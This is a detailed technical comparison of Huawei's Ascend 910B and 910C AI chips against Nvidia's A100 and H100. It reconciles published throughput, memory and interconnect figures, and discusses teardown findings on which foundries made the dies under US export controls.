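# Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C compared with Nvidia A100 and H100: chip specifications

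## The four chips and what their specifications measure

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and Nvidia's A100 and H100 are processors for training and running neural networks. The 910B's specifications are close to the A100's. The 910C has roughly three quarters to four fifths of the H100's throughput in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the matrix multiplication that makes up most of the work in a large language model. Both comparisons depend on which version of the Nvidia chip one picks and how one counts operations, and published comparisons often mix different versions and counting methods.

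People compare these chips mostly because US export controls keep Nvidia's better chips out of China. Nvidia responded to the first controls in 2022 with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The US government banned the sale of those to China too in October 2023, and Chinese buyers then had to consider how well a Huawei chip could replace an Nvidia one.

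### The chips

Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020. It is a single 826 mm² die with 54.2 billion transistors (Nvidia, 2020). The H100 followed in 2022. It is also a single die, slightly smaller at 814 mm², but a newer manufacturing process fitted 80 billion transistors onto it (Nvidia, 2022).

The 910B belongs to the second generation of a Huawei line that began with the Ascend 910 in 2019. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, traced the chip's first appearance in technical documents to October 2022 and thinks Huawei probably did not market it to outsiders before early 2023. The 910B comes in several models with peak FP16 speeds between 280 and 400 TFLOPS, compared with 312 for the A100.

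The 910C puts two dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Huawei engineers, describes them as identical compute dies that share eight memory stacks, and calls the chip the company's flagship of the 2024 era. The journalist 佳明 (2026), in *有钱也买不到？*, describes it as two 910Bs joined together. The research group Epoch AI puts each die at about 665 mm², so a 910C has some 60% more compute silicon than an H100.

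The Ascend names are easy to confuse. One model of the 2019 Ascend 910 was called the "Ascend 910 B", with a space, and is a different product from the 910B. Zuo and colleagues write "Ascend 910" throughout when they mean the 910C.

Buyers still want the 910C as of late 2026. It had sold out in China by the end of August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026), and 佳明 described purchasing managers at large AI developers calling in favors and paying in advance to secure a few thousand. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", which are tightly connected groups of up to 384 chips, and that supernodes of the newer Ascend 950 were in commercial use (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). Huawei's cloud arm opened an Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on November 30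 (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Ascend output falls far below domestic demand (Huxiu, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026).

The 910C is still much faster than the newer 950 for 16-bit work. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public reference notes on AI hardware, lists the fastest version of the 950 at 547 TFLOPS in FP16. The 950's gains are in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but Epoch AI rates its 8-bit performance at about half that of an H100.

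### What each figure measures

**Throughput** is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do in a second. It is measured in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or, for integers, TOPS. Manufacturers count multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total as two operations.

A chip's throughput depends on the number format. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Nvidia's matrix units run the two at the same speed. Using 8 bits doubles the rate, so the A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS in FP16 and 624 TOPS in INT8, an integer format. The H100 added FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that runs at the same speed as INT8. Neither the A100 nor the 910C has FP8 hardware. Zuo and colleagues argue that INT8 gives the 910C comparable efficiency, so its INT8 figure is the natural one to compare with the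 H100's INT8 or FP8 figure. Comparing the 910C's FP16 speed with the H100's FP8 speed favors the H100 by a factor of two because of the format alone.

**Memory capacity** is the amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the package. HBM consists of stacked memory dies that sit next to the compute die and connect to it through thousands of very short wires. Capacity limits the size of the model a chip can hold. At two bytes per parameter, 40 billion parameters fill 80 GB and 64 billion fill the 910C's 128 GB, which leaves no room for the data of the conversation in progress.

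**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory. It equals the width of the memory interface in bits multiplied by the number of transfers per second. The original A100 had a 5,120-bit interface running at 1,215 MHz with two transfers per cycle, which gives 12.4 trillion bits, or 1,555 GB, per second.

Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a language model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new step of output. Reading 80 GB once takes about 39 milliseconds at the A100's 2.04 TB/s and about 24 at the H100's 3.35 TB/s. A chip can use one read to serve many users' requests, which helps up to a point. When it reads in a long prompt, the chip processes many words together and does far more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Dividing peak FP16 throughput by bandwidth gives the number of operations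 per byte needed to keep the arithmetic units busy, which is about 295 for an H100 and 153 for an A100. Below those ratios, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed.

**Interconnect bandwidth** is the rate at which one chip exchanges data with others in the same tightly connected group. Large models need many chips working together, and slow links leave them idle. Each connection in Nvidia's NVLink carries 25 GB/s in each direction; the A100 has 12 connections and the H100 has 18. Nvidia adds the two directions together to get 600 and 900 GB/s, while Zuo and colleagues give every network figure for Huawei's system in one direction only. Comparing them requires halving Nvidia's numbers, to 300 and 450 GB/s, or doubling Huawei's.

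**Thermal design power (TDP)** is the sustained heat, in watts, that the cooling for one chip or card must be designed to remove. A working server also uses power for other processors, networking and fans, and a lightly loaded chip draws less than its TDP.

### How a peak figure comes about

Manufacturers do not need to run a program to state peak throughput. They multiply three numbers:

peak throughput = operations per cycle per core × number of cores × clock speed

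For Nvidia the "core" here is the streaming multiprocessor, a block of the chip with its own matrix units. Each one in the A100 performs 1,024 FP16 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, or 2,048 operations. The chip has 108 of them active and runs at up to 1.41 GHz:

2,048 × 108 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second, or 312 TFLOPS.

The H100 doubles the work per block to 4,096 operations per clock cycle and has 132 blocks in its fastest version. At the 1.83 GHz that Lockwood lists for low-precision work, this gives 989 TFLOPS. That is about 3.2 times the A100's figure, with a factor of 2 from the redesigned matrix units, 1.22 from the additional blocks and 1.30 from the faster clock.

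CSET applies the same formula to the 910B, using 8,704 operations per cycle for each core, which includes both vector and matrix arithmetic. The 910B has 20 to 25 active cores and the A100 has 108, but each 910B core does more than four times as many operations per cycle, so core counts are not useful for comparing chips from different makers.

The result is an upper limit that a chip would reach only if every core multiplied matrices in every cycle, at the highest clock speed, and never waited for data. Real programs run slower, some of them much slower.

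### Nvidia's figures by version

Nvidia sells the A100 and H100 in more than one form. SXM modules sit on a special board in servers with four or more of them. PCIe cards fit ordinary expansion slots and get less power and cooling. The table lists specifications for the 80 GB versions from Nvidia's A100 datasheet (2021) and H100 datasheet (February 2023). The dense H100 figures are half the printed ones, following the H100 datasheet's footnote.

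| | A100 SXM | A100 PCIe | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16/BF16 (TFLOPS) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 756 |
| Sparse FP16/BF16 (TFLOPS) | 624 | 624 | 1,979 | 1,513 |
| Dense INT8 (TOPS) | 624 | 624 | 1,979 | 1,513 |
| Dense FP8 (TFLOPS) | none | none | 1,979 | 1,513 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.04 | 1.94 | 3.35 | 2.0 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
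| TDP (W) | 400 | 300 | up to 700 | 300–350 |

The A100 versions differ mainly in power and in the number of chips that NVLink can join. The PCIe card connects to one other card through a bridge. An older A100 with 40 GB of memory has the same arithmetic speed and 1.56 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

The H100 PCIe card has 24% less peak throughput and 40% less memory bandwidth than the SXM module, because it has 114 active blocks instead of 132 and an older type of memory. Working the formula backwards gives a clock speed of about 1.62 GHz for the card and 1.83 GHz for the module. The card's maximum power is 350 watts, half the module's, so on paper it does more arithmetic per watt. The datasheet figures do not show whether it can hold its top clock speed within that limit under a heavy load.

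Two more sets of H100 figures are in circulation. At the 2022 launch, Nvidia gave preliminary estimates of 1,000 dense TFLOPS, 2,000 sparse TFLOPS and 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which some comparisons still repeat. A later Nvidia datasheet (2023) lists the H100 NVL with 188 GB of memory and 3,958 sparse FP16 TFLOPS, but those figures are for a pair of cards. Nvidia's current product page lists a single NVL card, with 94 GB and 1,671 sparse TFLOPS.

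### Dense and sparse throughput

The sparse figure causes the most confusion. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros if at least two weights in every group of four are zero. The hardware stores only the other two weights and their positions, and finishes the multiplication in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as done, which doubles the stated peak.

To use this feature, a developer has to train the network normally, remove half the weights in the required pattern, and then train further to recover the lost accuracy. Nvidia reports almost no loss in accuracy across dozens of networks pruned this way. But an unpruned model gains nothing from the feature, and speeding up training requires imposing the pattern early, which Nvidia still described as a research topic in 2020. Dense throughput is the sensible basis for comparing chips unless the model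 has the required pattern.

Nvidia's datasheets make it easy to mistake sparse speeds for dense ones. The A100 datasheet lists both 16-bit figures side by side, "312 TFLOPS | 624 TFLOPS", and marks the sparse one with an asterisk. The H100 datasheet lists only the sparse figure, 1,979 TFLOPS, and explains in a footnote that the dense figure is half that. Because 1,979 is also the H100's dense speed in FP8 and INT8, a reader who sees only the number can't tell which speed it refers to.

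At roughly 800 dense TFLOPS in FP16, the 910C has 40% of the H100's throughput if the H100 is rated at 1,979 TFLOPS, and 81% if it is rated at its dense figure of 989. The 1,979 figure includes operations the H100 skips, while the 910C's dense figure includes none.

The 910C's exact figure is less certain than this example suggests, but the plausible values are close together. Lockwood lists Huawei's 384-chip system at up to 300,000 TFLOPS, or about 781 per chip, which would be 79% of an H100. Zuo and colleagues report speeds per unit of compute that imply about 1,500 INT8 TOPS per package. If FP16 runs at half that rate, the 910C has about 750 TFLOPS, or 76% of an H100.

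All these percentages refer to the SXM module. A 910C at 800 TFLOPS would be about 6% above the H100 PCIe card, which has 756 dense TFLOPS.

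## What Huawei's documents say about compute and memory

Huawei sells at least four chips under the name 910B. The fastest has 43% more peak throughput than the slowest and twice the memory, so the 910B can be better or worse than the A100 depending on the version. CSET compiled the specifications below from Huawei's technical documentation and the manuals of servers that contain the chips. The INT8 column and the first clock speed are calculated values, explained later.

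| Model | Active cores | Clock (GHz) | Peak FP16 (TFLOPS) | Peak INT8 (TOPS) | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1, original | 25 | about 1.84 | 400 | 753 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 910B1, revised | 24 | unknown | none found | unknown | 64 | 1.6 |
| 910B2 | 24 | 1.8 | 376 | 708 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 | 313 | 590 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 | 280 | 527 | 32 | 0.8 |

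The 910B1 has two rows because CSET believes Huawei cut the chip's active cores from 25 to 24 at some point. CSET found no throughput figure from Huawei for the revised version.

The core counts probably reflect manufacturing problems. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made the 2019 chip, which had 30 to 32 active cores, but US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. CSET thinks the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the 910B. Either each die still has 32 cores and SMIC's process leaves only 20 to 25 of them usable, or Huawei designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips from each wafer.

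Huawei's manuals often don't make clear which chip they describe. Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide 08* (2025) covers a server of the 910B generation but calls its processors "Ascend 910", which is also the name of the 2019 chip. Huawei (2021) gives 2.56, 2.24 or 2 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) for a server with eight of the 2019 chips, which is 320, 280 or 250 TFLOPS per chip, with 32 GB of memory each. The 280 TFLOPS version has the same throughput and memory capacity as a 910B4, but its memory bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s is about 50% higher.

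The 320 TFLOPS figure commonly given for the 910B probably comes from the 2019 Ascend 910. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an entry in an online database of chip specifications, lists 32 cores and 320 TFLOPS with 64 GB of memory at 1,600 GB/s. The compute figures match the 2019 chip, while the memory figures match the 910B. No 910B model in CSET's list has 32 active cores or a peak of 320 TFLOPS.

### How Huawei counts the 910B's throughput

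With CSET's 8,704 operations per cycle per core, the 910B3's peak is:

8,704 × 20 × 1.8 billion ≈ 313 trillion operations per second, or 313 TFLOPS.

With 24 cores at the same clock speed, the result is 376 TFLOPS. The original 910B1 has 25 cores and needs a clock speed of about 1.84 GHz to reach 400 TFLOPS.

CSET also used the formula to correct Huawei's documentation. Huawei listed the 910B3's clock speed as 1.65 GHz. That would give it the same core count and clock speed as the 910B4, yet Huawei rates it 33 TFLOPS faster. A clock speed of 1.8 GHz gives exactly the 313 TFLOPS that Huawei states, so CSET treats 1.65 as an error. For the 910B4, some documents list 1.5 GHz and others 1.65 GHz, which give 261 and 287 TFLOPS. CSET chose 1.65 because 287 is closer to Huawei's figure of 280. That is still 2 to 3% off, so the formula is a good reconstruction but may not be exactly how Huawei calculated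 every figure.

The 8,704 operations come from one cube core, which multiplies matrices, and two vector cores, which do element-by-element arithmetic, such as turning a list of scores into probabilities. CSET calls this group of three one AI core. The chip analysis firm TechInsights reports that each core of the 2019 chip does 4,096 FP16 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, or 8,192 operations. CSET considers the core designs of the two generations very similar. If the cube core still does 8,192 operations per cycle, the two vector cores do the other 512, about 6% of the total.

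CSET found that Huawei's 320 TFLOPS figure for the 2019 chip counts only matrix arithmetic, while its figures for the 910B also count vector arithmetic. CSET attributes 40 of the 80 TFLOPS gain from 320 to 400 to a faster clock, 20 to a second vector unit in each core, and 20 to the change in counting.

That split doesn't fit CSET's own formula very well. It attributes 40 of the 910B1's 400 TFLOPS to vector units, but 6% of 400 is only about 24. The 2019 chip, with 32 cores, needs a clock of 1.22 GHz to reach 320 TFLOPS from matrix arithmetic alone. Adding its single vector unit per core, at 256 operations per cycle, brings it to 330. CSET says 340, which would require two vector units per core. CSET may have applied the 910B's 8,704 operations to the older chip and so counted the second vector unit twice, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. If vector units are equally wide in both generations,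 the split becomes about 60 TFLOPS from the clock (after the loss of seven cores), 10 from the extra vector unit and 10 from counting the vector unit that the 2019 chip already had.

So CSET is right about the change in counting, but its effect is probably half as large as CSET estimated.

Huawei's TFLOPS figures include the vector cores, which don't speed up matrix multiplication, while Nvidia's figures of 312 for the A100 and 989 for the H100 count only matrix units. A like-for-like comparison means reducing Huawei's figures by a seventeenth (512 out of 8,704). This lowers the 910B3 from 313 TFLOPS to 295, about 5% below the A100 instead of level with it. There is still a reasonable case for including the vector cores. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x* describes cube and vector units on separate cores, each of which loads its own program, so both can work at once. CSET suspects that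 Huawei left the vector units out in 2019 because machine-learning software could not use them directly.

Huawei still combines cube-core and vector-core throughput in its compute figures. Its *Product Features* page for a system of 64 Ascend 950DT chips lists 31.1 PFLOPS in FP16 and 58.8 in FP8. According to Lockwood, the 950's cube cores run FP8 at twice their FP16 speed. Doubling the whole FP16 figure would give 62.2 PFLOPS, but the listed numbers fit if 27.7 PFLOPS of the FP16 figure comes from cube cores and a fixed 3.4 from vector cores. With the same split, a 4-bit format that runs at four times the FP16 speed on the cube cores would reach 114.2 PFLOPS, and Huawei lists 114.1. Lockwood also notes that Huawei's white paper for the related 950PR gives combined cube and vector figures.

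The INT8 figures in the table exclude the vector cores. Each is double the cube cores' share of the FP16 figure, because the cube units of the 2019 chip do two INT8 steps in the time of one FP16 step. This assumes that the 910B kept the same ratio. Doubling the full published FP16 figure for the fastest model would give 800 TOPS instead of 753.

### Why the 910C has several peak figures

The 910C's FP16 peak is given as 708, 752, 781 or 800 TFLOPS. These figures differ mainly in whether they include vector arithmetic and which die they are based on.

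The 800 TFLOPS figure comes from the chip roadmap that Huawei presented in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C up to 800 TFLOPS in FP16, 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote at the same event, Xu (2025) gave only a total for the 384-chip system, up to 300 PFLOPS, without naming a number format. The 781 TFLOPS figure is that rounded total divided by 384, so it shouldn't be read as a specification.

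Calculating from core counts and clock speed gives lower results. Zuo and colleagues report that each of the 910C's two dies has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores. The table uses an assumed clock speed of 1.8 GHz, the same as the 910B2's. It also includes results for two dies that match the original 910B1.

| Assumption | FP16 per chip (TFLOPS) | 384 chips (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Two 24-core dies at 1.8 GHz, cube cores only | 708 | 272 |
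| Two 24-core dies at 1.8 GHz, cube and vector cores | 752 | 289 |
| Two 400-TFLOPS dies, cube and vector cores | 800 | 307 |

Xu's 300 PFLOPS could be 289 rounded up or 307 rounded down. *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (China Research Collective, 2026), a write-up of a Chinese article about the system, gives about 289 PFLOPS in BF16, which matches 752 TFLOPS per chip.

Huawei's engineers have used two of these figures in their own papers. The results of Zuo and colleagues imply roughly 1,500 INT8 TOPS, which is based on the 752 figure. When the chip reads prompts, it processes 6,688 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or 4.45 per second for each TFLOPS. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1,503 INT8 TOPS. A second pair of results, 5,655 and 3.76, gives 1,504, which is twice 752.

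The 752 figure includes vector throughput, so doubling it to get the 910C's INT8 peak doubles the vector part too. With cube cores alone, the peak would be 1,416 TOPS. The same division for the H100 in Huawei's paper gives about 1,977, nearly equal to Nvidia's dense 8-bit peak, which covers only matrix units. Including vector throughput only for the 910C slightly lowers its efficiency score in Huawei's comparison, because the same speed is divided by a larger peak.

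The lower figure comes from *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a program for one operation, attention, in which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text against each other. *AMLA* reports 614 TFLOPS on the 910C, or 86.8% of the theoretical maximum. This implies a maximum of about 707 TFLOPS, which is within 0.1% of the figure calculated from 48 cube cores at 1.8 GHz.

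The 752-TFLOPS figure for the 910C could mean slower dies with the vector cores included or faster dies without them, because the cube cores of two 400-TFLOPS dies would provide 753 TFLOPS on their own. Liao and colleagues tested the chips of the CloudMatrix384, the 384-chip system that Zuo and colleagues also used, and their peak of 707 TFLOPS fits only the slower dies. For that system, the 708 and 752 figures therefore describe the same hardware.

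It is less clear which hardware the 800 TFLOPS figure describes. To reach half of that, 400 TFLOPS, a 24-core die would need a clock of about 1.91 GHz, and a 25-core die about 1.84 GHz. Huawei may sell a faster version of the 910C, as it does with the 910B. CSET found documents for a chip called the "910C1", which suggests there may be several numbered versions. Alternatively, 800 may just be double the figure for the best 910B. None of the documents settles this, so 708 TFLOPS is the safest figure to compare with the H100's 989.

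### Whether the 910C has 24 cores or 48

CSET's account of the 910C seems to contradict all of this. CSET reports that early documentation for the 910C1 specified 50 cores, while later versions specified 24, the same as the revised 910B1. It concluded that Huawei had intended the 910C to double the 910B but cut it back to the 910B's level, possibly because of manufacturing problems.

A chip with 24 cores at 1.8 GHz has a peak of 376 TFLOPS, but Liao and colleagues measured 614 TFLOPS. So the 910C in Huawei's large systems can't be the reduced chip that CSET describes.

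The likely explanation is that Huawei changed what it counted as a processor. Huawei's software documentation page *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* says that two "Ascend AI Processors" form one module and that each compute node (a single server) has eight modules, or 16 processors. Zuo and colleagues count eight 910Cs in the same node, each with two dies, so one "processor" in Huawei's software appears to be one die. A separate Huawei software manual shows a configuration file with 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores for an "Ascend AI Processor", the same numbers that Zuo and colleagues give for a die.

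On this reading, the original figure of 50 cores covers two dies with 25 each, and the later figure of 24 covers only one die. Huawei would have disabled one more core on each die, reducing the total from 50 to 48. No Huawei document explains the change, so this is an inference, but it accounts for both of CSET's numbers and the measured speed.

### Memory capacity and bandwidth

The official memory figures are easier to reconcile because every Ascend chip in this comparison uses the same HBM2e stacks, each with 16 GB of memory and about 400 GB/s of bandwidth. The 910B1, 910B2 and 910B3 have four stacks, for 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s. The 910B4 has two, for 32 GB and 0.8 TB/s, and the 910C has eight, for 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s.

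Some comparisons give the 910B a memory bandwidth of 400 GB/s, which is the figure for a single memory stack. Most 910B models have 1,600 GB/s, and the 910B4 has 800 GB/s. The error makes the 910B appear to have 20% of the A100's bandwidth, but a 64 GB model has 78%.

The 910B4 is much weaker at generating text than you would expect from its 280 TFLOPS. A model with 15 billion parameters takes up 30 GB at two bytes per parameter, which just fits in the 910B4's memory. Reading the whole model once takes about 38 milliseconds on a 910B4 and 19 on a 910B3. The 910B4's cube cores must do about 330 operations per byte of data to be fully used, compared with 295 for the H100, about 221 for the 910C and about 184 for the 910B3.

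The 910C has 60% more memory capacity than the H100 and 96% of its bandwidth. Its memory stacks are an older, slower type, but it makes up for this by having more of them. Liao and colleagues list the memory as 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each die, and Huawei's software presents the dies as separate processors. A program that runs on one die therefore has only half the package's bandwidth, and a developer has to divide the work between the two dies to use all 128 GB at 3.2 TB/s.

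### The four chips side by side

The table lists three 910B models because a single column would hide most of the range in their specifications. All throughput rows after the first cover matrix units only. The lower 910C figure applies if the chip uses the same dies as in the CloudMatrix384, and the higher one applies if it uses two 400-TFLOPS dies. Nvidia's figures are for the 80 GB SXM modules, without sparsity.

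| | 910B4 | 910B3 | 910B1, original | 910C | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published FP16 peak (TFLOPS) | 280 | 313 | 400 | up to 800 | 312 | 989 |
| FP16, matrix units only (TFLOPS) | 264 | 295 | 376 | 708–753 | 312 | 989 |
| – relative to A100 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.27–2.41 | 1 | 3.17 |
| – relative to H100 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.32 | 1 |
| INT8, matrix units only (TOPS) | 527 | 590 | 753 | 1,416–1,506 | 624 | 1,979 |
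| Memory capacity (GB) | 32 | 64 | 64 | 128 | 80 | 80 |
| – relative to A100 or H100 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.04 | 3.35 |
| – relative to A100 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.57 | 1 | 1.64 |
| – relative to H100 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1 |

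## What teardowns and outside estimates add

The figures so far come from the manufacturers' documents or from calculations based on them. Outsiders have checked some of these figures by buying Ascend chips and taking them apart. In a teardown, an analyst grinds down the silicon and photographs it under a microscope to identify the die's size, number of cores, probable manufacturer and adjacent memory. For the 2019 Ascend 910, TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* offers buyers details of the manufacturing process, metal wiring layers, on-die memory cell types and manufacturing cost.

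A photograph can't show the clock speed, how many cores Huawei has switched off, or how much power the chip draws under load. Throughput depends on the clock speed and the number of active cores, so a teardown can't confirm a TFLOPS figure.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs of the 910B's die by someone who posts as Kurnalsalts. The die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 666 mm², and appears to have 25 cores. It is larger than the 2019 compute die, which measured 456 mm², and it probably wasn't made with 32 cores and then sold with at least seven disabled. CSET had suggested a smaller die or disabled cores as the two explanations for the 910B's core count. Huawei seems to sell this one design in versions that range from 264 to 376 TFLOPS in matrix arithmetic, depending on the number of active cores and the clock speed.

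The 910C also seems to come in more than one version. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's 384-chip system, gives 24 cores per die, as Huawei's engineers do. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 910C with 25 cores per die and 378.9 TFLOPS from each die's cube cores. That fits a clock speed of 1.85 GHz and gives 758 TFLOPS per package, or about 805 with the vector cores. Huawei's "up to 800 TFLOPS" therefore probably refers to this faster version and isn't rounded up from the slower one's figure.

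### Who made the dies

TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, ground down its processor, and identified it as a 910B made by TSMC. Bloomberg (2024) first reported the finding on October 22, 2024. It was surprising because TSMC had not been allowed to make chips for Huawei since September 2020, and most people had assumed SMIC made the 910B.

According to heise online's *Surprise*, both companies said they had done no business with each other since that date, and Huawei denied ever having launched the 910B. The article considered three explanations: old stock, continued production by TSMC (perhaps through a middleman), or an unusually exact copy of TSMC's process by SMIC. It noted that TechInsights had clearly identified SMIC's work in an earlier Huawei phone processor, which makes a simple mix-up between the two foundries less likely.

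The explanation that Huawei got TSMC wafers through a middleman has the most support. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that Huawei obtained about $500 million of these wafers through another company, Sophgo. They put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two.

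TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) then reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples. TSMC replied that the dies matched the one analyzed in October 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. If TSMC is right, the 910C contains two 910B dies, as people had said.

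Other reports name SMIC:

- Tom's Hardware attributed the photographed 910B die to SMIC, but only as something "believed". It thought the large area might reflect SMIC's less dense manufacturing process. A TSMC die of the same size would need another explanation, such as larger cores.
- Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* rejected a think tank's account of TSMC supplies and said that the 910B and 910C had nothing to do with TSMC. It also said that the 910C had only one compute die. The outlet later withdrew the claim about the single die.
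- Reuters reported in April 2025 that SMIC was making some main components of the 910C, while at least some 910Cs used TSMC chips originally made for Sophgo.

Patel and colleagues say that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others acquired had TSMC dies. That is strong evidence about those samples, but it doesn't show that SMIC made no dies for these chips. Reuters' account, in which the dies came from both companies, fits the teardowns and is probably right. The mix is also likely to have changed, since SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies and switch to SMIC's.

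The foundry matters for the specifications because two foundries rarely produce identical silicon, even from the same design. A 910C with SMIC dies might need more power than one with TSMC dies to reach the same clock speed. Nobody has published a comparison, so a power or speed measurement from one 910C may not hold for another.

### The memory

The teardowns are clearer about memory. Bloomberg reported that TechInsights found HBM2E from two Korean companies, Samsung in one 910C sample and SK Hynix in another. Patel and colleagues name Samsung as the main supplier and say Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each, before the export bans on this memory.

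Some listings give the 910C the newer HBM3 instead. EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910C* lists four stacks of HBM3 and 64 cores. Huawei's engineers describe eight stacks and 48 cube cores, and TechInsights found HBM2E in the chips. Four stacks would each need to deliver 800 GB/s to reach the correct total of 3.2 TB/s, so whoever compiled the listing may have chosen HBM3 to match that total. The listed capacity and bandwidth are still correct.

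### Outside estimates of throughput

The best-known estimate of the 910C's speed comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing power and AI policy. TrendForce's *Huawei's Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China's AI Race Heats Up* (2025) reports Heim's figures of about 800 TFLOPS in FP16 and 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and puts the chip's performance at nearly 80% of an H100's. The FP16 and bandwidth figures are exactly double those of the best 910B, and Heim described the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package.

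SemiAnalysis gives 780 TFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. This is the 781 TFLOPS figure rounded, since SemiAnalysis uses the same total of 300 PFLOPS for the 384-chip system. Neither estimate looks like an independent measurement. Heim appears to have doubled the 910B specification, and SemiAnalysis appears to have divided the system specification by the number of chips. The estimates agree because both are derived from Huawei's figures, so their agreement is not further evidence that those figures are correct.

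Estimating throughput from die area works poorly. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* assumed that the 910B's throughput grew by 25% over the 2019 chip's 320 TFLOPS, in proportion to its silicon area. The result, 400 TFLOPS, matches the fastest 910B, but mostly by luck. The compute die grew by 46% and has fewer cores, and the throughput gain came from faster clocks and from counting the vector units.

According to Heim, each 910C die sits on its own silicon interposer, a base whose very dense wiring connects the die to its memory. The two interposers connect through an ordinary organic substrate with much coarser wiring, so the link between the dies should be slow. Zuo and colleagues give its speed as 270 GB/s in each direction, about a sixth of the 1,600 GB/s that each die gets from its own memory. A program that often needs data from the other die's memory will run much slower than one would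 expect from the package's total memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s.

### Throughput per area

The 910C has about 60% more compute silicon than the H100 but less throughput. BestHub's *Inside Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip*, a weak source, attributes the same 60% estimate to Heim. The table shows matrix throughput per unit of compute-die area.

| | Compute-die area (mm²) | Dense FP16, matrix units only (TFLOPS) | TFLOPS per mm² |
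|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1, original | 666 | 376 | 0.57 |
| 910C | 1,330 | 708–758 | 0.53–0.57 |
| A100 | 826 | 312 | 0.38 |
| H100 | 814 | 989 | 1.21 |

With Huawei's published 800 TFLOPS, the 910C would reach 0.60 TFLOPS per square millimeter. The H100 delivers at least twice as much either way. Part of this advantage comes from its newer manufacturing process, which fits about 50% more transistors into the same area than the A100's. The rest comes from the design and the clock speed.

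Huawei's dies do 40 to 50% better than the A100 on this measure. The A100 is also a 7 nm chip, so Huawei's design looks quite competitive for its manufacturing generation. The comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's advantage, because the A100 devotes part of its area to 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work, and Xue and colleagues list no 64-bit throughput for the Ascend chips.

Die area matters more to Huawei than to users because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so each wafer yields fewer good ones. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, a chip that depends more on SMIC.

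### Interconnect

The 910C's scale-up bandwidth appears as 350, 392, 784 and about 800 GB/s. All four figures describe the same links.

According to Zuo and colleagues, each 910C die has seven transceivers that each run at 224 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 28 GB/s. Each die therefore provides 196 GB/s in one direction, and the two dies together provide 392 GB/s. Counting both directions gives 784 GB/s, the figure that Tom's Hardware lists in its table of Huawei's roadmap. Xu said that the Ascend 950's 2 TB/s was 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, which implies 800 GB/s, probably a rounded figure.

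The 350 GB/s figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which gives 2,800 Gb/s in one direction (there are eight bits in a byte). The package has 14 transceivers, which works out to exactly 200 Gb/s each. SemiAnalysis probably counted only the useful data, while Huawei counted the full 224 Gb/s per transceiver. Links of this kind normally use some of their raw speed for encoding and error correction.

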